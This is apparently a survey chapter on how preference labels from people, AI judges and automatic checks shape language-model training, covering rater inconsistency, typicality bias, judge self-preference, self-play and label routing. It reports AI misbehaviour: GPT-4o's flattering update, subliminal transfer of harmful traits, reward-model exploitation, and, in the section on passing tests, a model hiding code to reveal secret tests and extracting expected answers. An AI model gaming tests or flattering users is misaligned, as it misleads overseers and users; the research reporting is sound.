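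Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in the PRISM dataset in which one person had scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One rater scored the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the answer's content gave no basis for a preference. In another 14, the raters seemed to have formed a view on the spot. For example, one person gave both 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the figures describe types of inconsistency and don't show how common it is.

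In PluriHarms, raters scored how harmful various prompts were, and three pairs of prompts had the same meaning in different words. In 16.7 per cent of comparisons within these pairs, a rater's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. The paper also reports inconsistency in 36 per cent of all its PluriHarms comparisons, but four of the seven pairs compared differ in meaning, so raters had good reason to score them differently.

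Random answers add noise, so the developer needs more labels. If half the raters in the earlier example answer at random, the average preference for B falls to 0.05, and the developer needs 1,600 labels instead of 400 for the same reliability.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found a bias, with the more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters scoring prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts, so a developer's choice of which raters to count can change whether a prompt is judged safe.

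The consistent raters are not necessarily right. A rater who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Ghafouri and colleagues have not established whether filtering raters by consistency produces better reward models. They found that demographic, ideological and psychological measures explained little of the inconsistency, so a developer can't easily screen for it when hiring.

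Repeating questions also fails to detect a rater who consistently applies an unintended meaning. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Both can be consistent, and their disagreement then reflects an unclear instruction more than a difference in values. An AI judge would probably score a greeting more consistently than these raters did, but if people have no preference, its scores wouldn't reflect one.

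### A taste for familiar text

People tend to like things that are familiar and easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested whether this tendency, which they call typicality bias, affects preference data. They took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness scores from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored correctness and helpfulness separately. They measured how typical each answer was by the average log probability that a base model gave to its tokens.

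The more typical of two answers tended to get the higher helpfulness score. An answer's predicted chance of winning rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in typicality went from one standard deviation against it to one in its favour.

Zhang and colleagues represent the taste as an addition to the reward:

reward = true quality + α × log(base model's probability of the answer)

Here α is the strength of the taste. In the formula for the ideal result of RLHF, where β is the penalty weight, this gives:

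new probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true quality / β)

Suppose α is four times β, which makes the first exponent 5. If a base model tells one of two equally good jokes 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, the trained model tells them 88 and 12 per cent of the time. The raters' taste for common answers matters most when many answers are about equally good, because it breaks the tie. Self-rewarding with the model's own probabilities has the same mathematical effect, but here the push towards the common answer comes from the raters.

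Zhang and colleagues used the HelpSteer data to estimate α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. These values can't go straight into the formula, because they were estimated from average probabilities per token, while the formula uses the probability of a whole answer.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that typicality bias persists as the preference data grows, and that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve it. Yet by Lambert's rule, this data should have little bias.

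Switching to AI labels may not help either. Zhang and colleagues checked 2,500 pairs from each of four more datasets and found that the preferred answer was the more probable one roughly 54 to 62 per cent of the time. They present this as evidence about human raters, but GPT-4 labelled one of the datasets and another combines human and AI labels. They also could not control for correctness in these datasets, so part of the effect may arise because better answers are also more probable. If the effect is real, AI judges appear to favour more probable answers too.

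### Where variety disappears

Typicality bias cannot fully explain why chatbots' answers are so similar. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how varied the output of the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 was after each stage of training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and calculated how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the changes as percentages of the base model's variety.

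| Version of Olmo 3 | Imitating example answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The reasoning version of Olmo 3 lost most of its variety by imitating answers from two other models, before it saw any preference data. The preference data for both versions also came from models, so human raters' taste could have influenced Olmo 3 only indirectly.

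Other researchers attribute the loss of variety to a different stage of training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which fine-tuning preserved variety and direct preference optimisation reduced it. The two versions of Olmo 3 went through the same kinds of training with different data, and lost variety at different stages. This suggests that the data used at each stage affects variety more than the method does.

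Some of the loss is welcome, because trained models stop giving many of their wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked at correct answers alone, only 38 per cent of the loss remained on a set of programming problems, but 83 per cent remained on a test of following precise instructions.

The conflict between quality and variety was sharpest in story writing. The number of distinct kinds of story fell by 63 per cent, yet an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. Both results can be right, because an AI or human judge comparing one pair of stories at a time can't detect that one of them resembles the last ten the model wrote.

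Preference training suppresses variety, but a developer generating synthetic data can recover some of it by changing the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model five times for a joke about cars, it told the same joke each time. When they instead asked for several answers at once, each with an estimate of its probability, variety in creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1.

### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

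People also reward agreement and praise. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, lists flattery as a known bias in human preference data. It also warns that an answer's style, opening words and speed can affect votes. Flattery is a particular problem when users rate their own conversations, because the rater is the person being flattered.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* that the update had added a reward calculated from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery, and that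 user ratings had probably made the problem worse because they can favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI had changed several things at once and did not report how much each contributed, so it is unclear what user ratings would have done alone. Such a bias can still pass the usual tests. In this case, the automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the release.

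The obvious test for drift is to ask people which of two models they prefer, and they would probably have chosen the flattering one. More ratings of the same kind would have made that result look more certain. The early warning also came from people, but their job was to examine the model's behaviour rather than get help from it. The task a developer gives people can therefore matter as much as whether it consults them.

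### Judges that favour their own kind

AI judges have biases that people have no reason to share. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines self-preference as a model's tendency to favour its own outputs over text from people or other models. A model can do this without recognising the text as its own, but in experiments with news summaries, fine-tuning that made models better at recognising their own summaries also made them favour those summaries more.

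Another possible cause is that judges give higher scores to predictable text, and a model's own text is among the most predictable to it. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) cites supporting work by Wataoka and colleagues, in which judges gave easily predicted text higher scores than people did, whoever had written it.

Training could therefore create a self-reinforcing loop if it makes a model's writing more predictable and also makes the model favor predictable writing when it acts as a judge. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this with OLMo-2 and Zephyr, two families of open models with 7 billion parameters. They had the model from each stage of training write very short stories and then compare 200 pairs of stories written by the other family's models.

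As expected, training made the models' stories more predictable. Measured by the other family's base model, surprisal per token was 7 to 9 per cent lower for OLMo-2 and 24 to 25 per cent lower for Zephyr. But when Nik Khah and Bahreini asked the judges which of two stories was better, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as a percentage point. They used only ten prompts, so they can't rule out growth of about 5 points for the pairs that differed most.

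Training made the judges more sensitive to the length of a story and to the order in which the two stories appeared. It also made every judge fail a check that both base models had passed, which asked whether a story was more creative than the same story with its words in random order. One judge chose the scrambled version 87 per cent of the time. All the trained judges passed when asked which text was better instead of which was more creative.

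These are small models, and stories are an unusual task, but the results qualify the idea that AI labels have low noise. A judge may consistently give one label when a pair is in one order and the opposite label when the order is reversed. Averaging over both orders removes a fixed preference for one position. There is no equally simple fix when the judge doesn't understand the question, and a developer would detect this only by including pairs with an obvious right answer.

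Judges also favour models related to them, a problem called preference leakage. Li and colleagues demonstrated it in *Preference Leakage* (2025) by training small models on answers written by larger ones and then using the larger models as judges. Each judge tended to favour the model trained on its answers. According to Nik Khah and Bahreini's summary of the work, models can be related through training data or a shared ancestor.

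Leakage casts some doubt on any experiment in which the same model generates the training data and judges the results. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, for example, GPT-4 was both teacher and judge, so leakage could have inflated the scores of the models trained on GPT-4's outputs. A judge from an unrelated model family avoids this particular bias.

### Mistakes that models share

Using another company's model doesn't help when both models make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of benchmark results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models picking at random from three wrong options would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different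 companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues reported the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, after controlling for those models' accuracy. This resembles self-preference, but it can occur between models with no known family connection.

Shared errors limit what a developer gains by using several judges. Suppose three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right about 90 per cent of the time, and a larger panel can get close to 100 per cent. If all the judges make the same mistake in 10 per cent of cases, and their other mistakes are independent, the majority vote of three is right about 87 per cent of the time, and no panel of any size can exceed 90 per cent. In the shared cases, the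 judges will unanimously choose the wrong answer.

*MultiSoc-4D* (2026) gives an example of such agreement. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok labelled Bengali social media posts, and their labels had very similar distributions. The models strongly favoured the safest options, labelling about 65 per cent of posts "neutral" in sentiment and more than 95 per cent neither hateful nor sarcastic. The distributions alone don't prove an error, because most posts may really be neutral. But a developer couldn't treat the agreement as four independent confirmations, because the models' labels are close to a single opinion. Labels from Bengali speakers would show whether the models are missing sarcasm and abuse.

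### Answers that no model gives

The similarity extends to what models write. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and compared different models' answers to such requests. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the metaphors fell into two groups, a larger one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. The researchers also collected 25 human ratings for each answer in a set. AI judges and reward models matched these ratings less well when people's tastes differed.

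Wu and Khatua, in *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, had the same problem when they tried to train a model to reply to Reddit posts as real users would. One post asked whether social media and politics were ruining people's lives. A model with a simple prompt gave a balanced answer. With a more detailed prompt, it took a side but gave much the same reasons each time. Real users mocked the post, replied with strong emotion or explained why Reddit was becoming more political. One objected that ignoring politics is a privilege.

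They then used the same method to train one model on 10,000 synthetic replies and another on about 10,000 real ones, rewarding similarity to the reference replies. The reward rose steadily with synthetic data and barely moved with real data. A developer who tested only on synthetic replies would have concluded that the method worked.

To find out why, Wu and Khatua measured how predictable the replies were to Qwen3-8B, an open model trained on neither set. Replies from GPT-4o mini, a different company's model, were about as predictable to it as its own. The human replies covered a much wider and less probable range. A narrower range of replies is easier to match, which would account for the rising reward. Wu and Khatua also suggest that language models are converging on a shared representation of the world, but this experiment doesn't test that. They chose real data for their simulator, but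 said that more varied prompts or a small set of real replies as a starting point might improve synthetic data.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Some errors leave no trace that a judge could object to. Cloud, Le and colleagues demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning*, another paper from 2025. They instructed a model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any output that was not a valid list of numbers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model, without the instruction, on the remaining lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards.

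Harmful tendencies passed from one model to another in the same way. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different origins, which suggests that the numbers carried no hidden message that any reader could decode. The researchers' explanation is that when two models start with the same parameters, a small training step that makes one imitate any of the other's outputs also moves its parameters towards the other's. The imitating model can then pick up traits unrelated to those outputs.

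In a follow-up, *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi and colleagues reproduced the transfer but found that small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, usually suppressed it. That makes accidental transfer less likely in a varied dataset, though developers often train a model on the output of others in the same family. A human rater who read every list of numbers would find nothing wrong. People could detect the trait only if they thought to ask the finished model about owls.

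### What human labels would change

Human labels are most useful against errors that arise because an AI judge shares a lineage with the models it compares. Human raters have no such connection and no reason to share the models' particular mistakes. A developer can find this kind of bias by having people label only part of the dataset. If human labels have a standard deviation of 1 and the judge has a consistent bias of 0.15 on a certain kind of comparison, about 180 human labels are enough to put the bias two standard errors from zero. The developer can then change the judge or correct its scores statistically.

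The same labels can introduce errors that the AI judge didn't have. Users who rate their own conversations are likely to add a preference for flattery, and raters who hurry through unfamiliar questions will add sensitivity to wording. Instructions, repeated questions and raters who weren't part of the conversation should reduce these effects, at a higher cost per label. In Lambert's rule, human data is reliable once a developer has done this work, so its "low bias" comes partly from careful collection.

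Mixing human and AI labels in any proportion does not remove a bias that people and AI judges share. Suppose answer B is truly better than answer A by 0.1, but people and the AI judge both overrate A by 0.12 because it is more familiar. The judge overrates A by another 0.1 because a related model wrote it. The judge therefore rates A higher by 0.12, and people rate it higher by 0.02. Replacing the judge with people removes a little less than half of the error, but A is still rated higher. To correct the shared bias, the developer would have to ask a different question, such as which of two whole sets of answers is more useful.

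Human raters and AI judges can also choose only among the answers they see. A rater who sees five versions of the same joke can pick the best wording. To add a different joke to the training data, the developer needs a person to write it or a model that still produces it.

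## Learning from tests, proofs and games without human labels

For some tasks a developer needs no judge, human or AI. A Go program that ends the game with more territory has won, even if every expert disliked its moves. Neither flattery nor a judge's taste for familiar text can change that result. This is the strongest case against collecting human preference data, because an automatic result avoids both the cost of raters and their errors. It also rewards good ideas that raters would fail to recognise, such as a strange move that wins the game, so their judgement doesn't limit what the model can learn.

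### What the rules of Go supplied

In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without human games. It began with random moves and improved by playing against itself. After three days of training it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 40 days it was stronger than every earlier version.

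The rules determined which moves were legal, when the game ended and who won. They applied to any position the program reached, including ones no person had ever played, and checking them took very little computation. Self-play gave the program an opponent of equal strength, so the outcome was rarely certain in advance and the program could learn from it. DeepMind's later system MuZero planned its moves using a model of the game it had learned, without access to the rules, but its training still required the result of each game.

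### How a check adds information

A language model can learn from a verifiable reward in much the same way. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the method that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero and R1. The model writes a group of answers to one question, a program scores each answer, and the training compares every score with the rest of the group:

advantage = (answer's reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

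Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose the model writes 16 answers, and the program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If four are correct, each of them has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a correct answer much more strongly when correct answers are rare.

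The new information comes from the check. Rewarding a model according to its own probabilities makes it more likely to repeat its most common answer even when that answer is wrong, whereas a check that rejects the answer makes the model less likely to give it. Running a program can also show what it prints when neither the model nor a human rater could have worked that out.

Each pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, and a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. If the model succeeds once in 100 attempts, a result carries about 0.08 bits on average. A human choice between two answers also carries at most one bit, so the advantage of a check is its accuracy and lower price.

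The method has nothing to reinforce if every answer in the group is wrong. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has only a 1.6 per cent chance of solving it at least once in a group of 16. So the model has to be fairly capable before this training starts, and it gets that capability from predicting text.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1

R1-Zero's reward gave equal weight to accuracy, which a program checked, and to format, meaning whether the model put its reasoning and its answer between the right markers. Neither depended on how the model reasoned. Guo and colleagues left out example answers because people's written solutions often omit the steps in which they check and reconsider their work, and a model that imitates such solutions may never learn them.

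In 10,400 training steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, well above the average human competitor. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised accuracy to 86.7 per cent. The model's answers grew longer, and it stopped more often to check its work or try another approach, although it had been given no examples of how to do so.

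The reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The model was weak at writing and at answering general questions, which the reward did not cover.

With R1, DeepSeek tried to fix the faults while keeping the reasoning ability. It first trained the model on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a readable, conversational style. The model became much better at following instructions, but its AIME score fell to 59 per cent, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small dataset. Further reinforcement learning and a larger set of examples brought the score back to 78.1 per cent.

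The final stage combined the automatic checks with two reward models. For the helpfulness model, DeepSeek-V3, the company's existing assistant, compared 66,000 pairs of answers. It judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and the developers kept only pairs with a clear difference. The safety model learned from 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines.

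| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 before the final stage | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 46.6% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, scored by an AI judge | 24.7% | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| Arena-Hard, scored by an AI judge | 53.6% | 75.6% | 92.3% |

The final stage made little difference to R1's mathematics but greatly improved its responses to open-ended requests. Part of the gain on Arena-Hard may be an artefact, because DeepSeek-V3 compared the training pairs using that benchmark's prompt format. The results are evidence that general use needs some preference signal, but they don't show whether that signal has to come from people, because no person judged the helpfulness pairs.

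The developers used the preference rewards in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because with more steps the model began to exploit the reward models. They had avoided reward models for reasoning tasks for the same reason.

R1-Zero also started with human writing, because its base model had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a great deal of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues say that this exposure let the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may also have learned indirectly from those models.

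### A model that sets its own programming tasks

R1-Zero still needed a collection of questions with known answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed this need by having one model both set the tasks and solve them, with Python used to check its work.

Each task has a program, an input and an output. For example, a program that reverses a list and drops the first item turns the input [3, 1, 2] into the output [1, 3]. The model proposes the program and the input, and Python runs them to find the output. The model then has to work out one missing part from the other two. It may have to predict the output, find an input that would produce it, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. Python checks the answer, so the reward doesn't depend on the model's assessment of its own work.

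The model also earns a reward for setting useful tasks:

reward for a task = 1 − share of attempts that succeed

A task earns no reward if every attempt at it succeeds or every attempt fails. Zhao and colleagues' formula gives 0.875 to a task solved in one of eight attempts and only 0.5 to a task solved in four of eight, although they describe moderately difficult tasks as earning the most.

Two models with 7 billion parameters gained 10.9 and 15.2 points on mathematics benchmarks after training only on these programming tasks. The method scored an average of 1.8 points higher than earlier models on mathematics and programming together, even though those models had trained on tens of thousands of examples chosen by people. Gains rose with model size, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 13.2 with 14 billion.

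In such papers, "zero data" means no data supplied after the base model's training. The Qwen models used here had already learned from vast amounts of text and code, and the researchers had chosen the three kinds of task. The reward measured only performance on those tasks. When Zhao and colleagues applied the method to a Llama model, the model occasionally produced what they call concerning chains of thought, and they recommend further work on safety.

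### Whether self-play levels off

Python can check answers only for tasks that a program can express. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to do without an external check in *R-Zero*. They start with two copies of a base model, called the Challenger and the Solver. The Challenger writes questions at the edge of the Solver's ability, and the Solver tries to answer them. The Solver then trains on its most common answer to each question as the label.

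Scores on the *R-Zero* project page, averaged over mathematics and general reasoning, show how the gains developed:

| Base model | Before training | Untrained Challenger | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 27.1 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 34.9 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 34.5 | 36.4 | 37.9 | 38.5 | 38.7 |

The first round produced 95 per cent of the smaller model's total gain and 81 per cent of the larger one's. Progress slowed partly because the method rewards the Challenger most for questions on which about half of the Solver's answers agree, and a majority vote on those questions is a poor guide to the truth. As the questions get harder, more of the labels are wrong, and each wrong label is a mistake the Solver already tends to make. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of correct labels in R-Zero fell from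 79 to 63 per cent and that performance declined after three or four rounds.

Liu and colleagues identify a second problem, which is that a model writing questions for a copy of itself can draw only on knowledge the two share. They therefore give the question writer, called the Challenger, a document that the solver, called the Reasoner, is not given. The Challenger writes a question whose answer is in the document, and that answer becomes the label. The Challenger's reward is highest when half of the Reasoner's attempts succeed.

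One of their documents gives the sizes and distances of the Sun and Moon. Early in training, the Challenger generated a question about the Moon's diameter. Later, it generated one about how far an alien planet must be from its star if a moon of a given size and distance exactly covers the star during an eclipse. The later question requires reasoning about proportions, but the correct option is also the real distance from the Earth to the Sun, which a model might recognise.

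Liu and colleagues ran their method and the two earlier ones on the same base models and averaged the scores over 11 benchmarks:

| Base model | Before training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker, 3 billion parameters | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
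| OctoThinker, 8 billion parameters | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 32.4 |

The methods differ in more than their use of documents. For instance, changing only the Challenger's reward to Absolute Zero's formula lowered the smaller Qwen model's score from 44.9 to 40.7. Removing only the documents, a more direct test of their effect, lowered the same model's score from 43.9 to 40.7, so self-play alone provided about 60 per cent of the improvement.

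Liu and colleagues write that models without an outside source "inevitably plateau or collapse". The evidence supports a plateau for small models over a few rounds, but it doesn't show that one is inevitable, and R-Zero's larger model was still improving slightly in the third round. The documents in SPICE came from the web, where people wrote most of the text, so a method that needs no human labels did better when it drew on human writing again.

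Several successors also add an outside source. *Agent0*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, describes earlier self-training as limited by the model's existing abilities and gives the model tools. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a model to answer questions with a search engine and reports that it matches or beats strong models trained on prepared questions. In *MM-Zero* (2026), one model writes code that draws pictures and another answers questions about them.

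Other methods stay closer to R-Zero. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) does not train the Challenger, but it still takes its labels from the Solver's pooled answers, so it keeps the weakness of the majority vote. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge that develops along with the other two models. *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended writing, where no program can check the answer.

### The argument for learning from experience

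*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) extends the case for automatic rewards far beyond games and code. David Silver led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They argue that high-quality human data is running out and that imitating people cannot produce discoveries people have not made. They expect AI systems to learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

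Their example from mathematics is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated 100 million more, using a program that checks every step, and became the first AI system to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton object to preference data because people judge an output before seeing its consequences. An expert who compares two cake recipes on paper, for example, judges them before anyone has baked a cake. They call this prejudgement and argue that it prevents a system from finding recipes better than the expert can recognise. Someone who eats the cake and reports how it tasted is measuring a consequence. Silver and Sutton call such signals grounded, and they include human reports along with heart rate, exam results, profit, carbon dioxide levels and "likes". Their proposal would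 therefore keep people in training but ask them to report consequences rather than judge outputs in advance.

They also accept that one fixed signal would be a poor guide for a general assistant. If a user asked for help getting fitter, a neural network would combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward, then adjust the combination over time based on how satisfied the user reported being. A small amount of human feedback could therefore direct a large amount of automatic learning.

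*Experience Is More Than Reward*, a reply on a personal website, objects that the essay leaves the hardest questions open: which observations should count as rewards, which should take priority when two conflict, and how later evidence should change what the system has already learned. A fitness assistant would face these questions immediately, because a user who trains through an injury will record more steps at first but feel worse a month later.

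OpenAI partly blamed thumbs-up ratings for GPT-4o's flattery. Those ratings were also grounded signals, since users gave them after reading the answers. Silver and Sutton could reply that a thumbs-up comes too soon to measure the consequences of advice. A later signal would measure them better but would take longer to collect and be harder to trace to any one answer.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people have fewer chances to intervene when systems act on their own for long periods, and that moving away from human data may make systems harder to understand. They hope that signs of human concern would prompt corrections to a badly chosen reward before it did serious harm, but they don't guarantee this.

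### Passing the test without doing the task

Models have come far in programming, where work can be checked automatically. In *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, Buntz (2026) reported that the model scored 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, and 91.9 when several copies shared the work. Buntz adds that OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that the model has cheated on some tasks.

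METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the same model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The test has more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

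| How METR counted the detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

The first and last estimates come from the same attempts but differ by a factor of more than 20. METR considers none of the three reliable and notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

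Every attempt in the disputed group could count as a success by the automatic score alone. People had to decide that reading the hidden answers was not a legitimate way to do the task. METR tested a finished model, and its findings don't show what caused the cheating. A simple calculation shows what can happen when a training check accepts such attempts.

Suppose a model cheats in 1 per cent of its attempts and always passes when it does, while its honest attempts pass 20 per cent of the time. If each new model imitates only the previous model's passing attempts, the odds of cheating grow fivefold in every round. The share of attempts that cheat rises from 1 per cent to 5, 20, 56 and 86 per cent over four rounds. The measured pass rate would rise from about 21 to 89 per cent even if honest attempts did not improve. In practice they would also improve, which would slow the growth in cheating.

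A developer can add a check for cheating, but a model may learn to get past the check too. METR was reassured that the misbehaviour was fairly open and that OpenAI had detected and reported incidents of it. If future models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that training had taught them to avoid detection. It supports OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, because that could teach the model to hide its intentions.

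### Which tasks have a checkable answer

Whether a task is checkable is a matter of degree. Most checks establish something narrower than what the user wants, and the difference varies from task to task:

| Task | What a check can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Playing Go | Who won | Almost nothing, if the aim is to win |
| Proving a theorem in a formal language | That every step follows | Whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended |
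| Solving a problem with a known answer | That the final answer matches | Whether the reasoning is sound |
| Writing software | That it passes the chosen tests | Whether it does what its users need |
| Giving health advice | How certain measurements changed later | Which measurements matter, and what caused the change |
| Writing a eulogy or discussing abortion | Length, format and language | Whether the answer is any good |

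Even in the last row, some rewards can be computed automatically. To stop R1 from mixing languages, its developers rewarded the share of words in the intended language, which a program can calculate. The reward slightly reduced the model's performance, and they kept it only because people prefer reasoning they can read, so it depended on a human preference even though it needed no human labels.

A developer can train a model well beyond its starting ability in games, formal proofs and problems with known answers without collecting preferences. The same is true of software only to the extent that the tests capture the program's purpose, and METR's results show how much tests can miss. Guo and colleagues found no reliable automatic reward for writing. For such tasks, they used examples prepared by people and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Other developers have experts write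 a checklist for each task, which a model can then apply.

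## Combining a small amount of human judgement with AI feedback

When a task has no automatic check, a developer can have an AI judge do most of the labelling and pay people to do a small part of it. Human labels can cost much more than the $1 mentioned earlier, and Lambert puts the upper end above $10 per prompt. For 100,000 comparisons, human labels at $1 to $10 each would cost $100,000 to $1 million, while an AI judge would cost under $1,000. If people labelled 6 per cent of the comparisons and the judge labelled the rest, the total would be about $7,000 to $61,000.

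Money spent on human labels is wasted if they are simply pooled with a much larger number of AI labels. If an AI judge has a bias of 0.15 towards one kind of answer, pooling 400 unbiased human labels with 10,000 of the judge's reduces the bias only to 0.144. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* that such mixing does not generally correct a judge's bias and may reinforce it. The developer therefore has to decide what purpose the human labels will serve.

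### Sending hard cases to people

Under routing, people label the cases that the AI judge is likely to get wrong, and the judge labels the rest. According to Lambert, research that tested models on a broad range of tasks found that this worked better than using only people or only the AI judge.

The difficulty is finding those cases without knowing the right labels. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for labels that don't fit the pattern of the others:

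1. A general-purpose model such as GPT-4o labels every pair, following a task description, the user's principles and a few examples.
2. A reward model learns from these labels and then scores the same pairs. The program ranks the pairs by how far the labelled winner outscores the loser.
3. Pairs at the top of the ranking keep their AI labels. At the very bottom, where the reward model strongly contradicts the label, the program reverses it. People label the pairs just above those.
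4. A new reward model learns from the human labels and the more reliable AI labels, and the process repeats. The program includes each human label several times, to give it more weight, and leaves out many doubtful AI labels.

This works because a reward model mostly learns what the labels have in common. If the judge usually picks accurate summaries but once picked an inaccurate one, the reward model will probably still score the accurate summary in that pair higher.

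Xu and colleagues tested the method on conversations and on summaries of Reddit posts. They used the datasets' existing human labels instead of collecting new ones. To calculate the win rates below, they had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the trained models' responses with the starting model's.

| | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs that people labelled | 6% | 7% |
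| Agreement with human labels, GPT-4o alone | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Agreement with human labels after routing | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Win rate, AI labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Win rate, same number of human labels placed at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Win rate, routing | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Win rate, human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Routing did better than labelling everything by hand, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the removal of noisy human labels. An AI judge decided the win rates, so people might not agree that routing did better. The 88 per cent agreement on summaries is surprisingly high, because Lee and colleagues report that human raters of such summaries agreed with each other less often. The test labels were probably cleaner than ordinary human choices, or the pairs were easier to judge.

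In a further experiment, the benefit of human labels depended on how they were used. After five rounds without human labels, the reward model for conversations agreed with people 75.7 per cent of the time. Adding human labels alone raised agreement to only 75.8 per cent. When the human labels were also repeated and doubtful AI labels were removed, agreement rose to 87.7 per cent.

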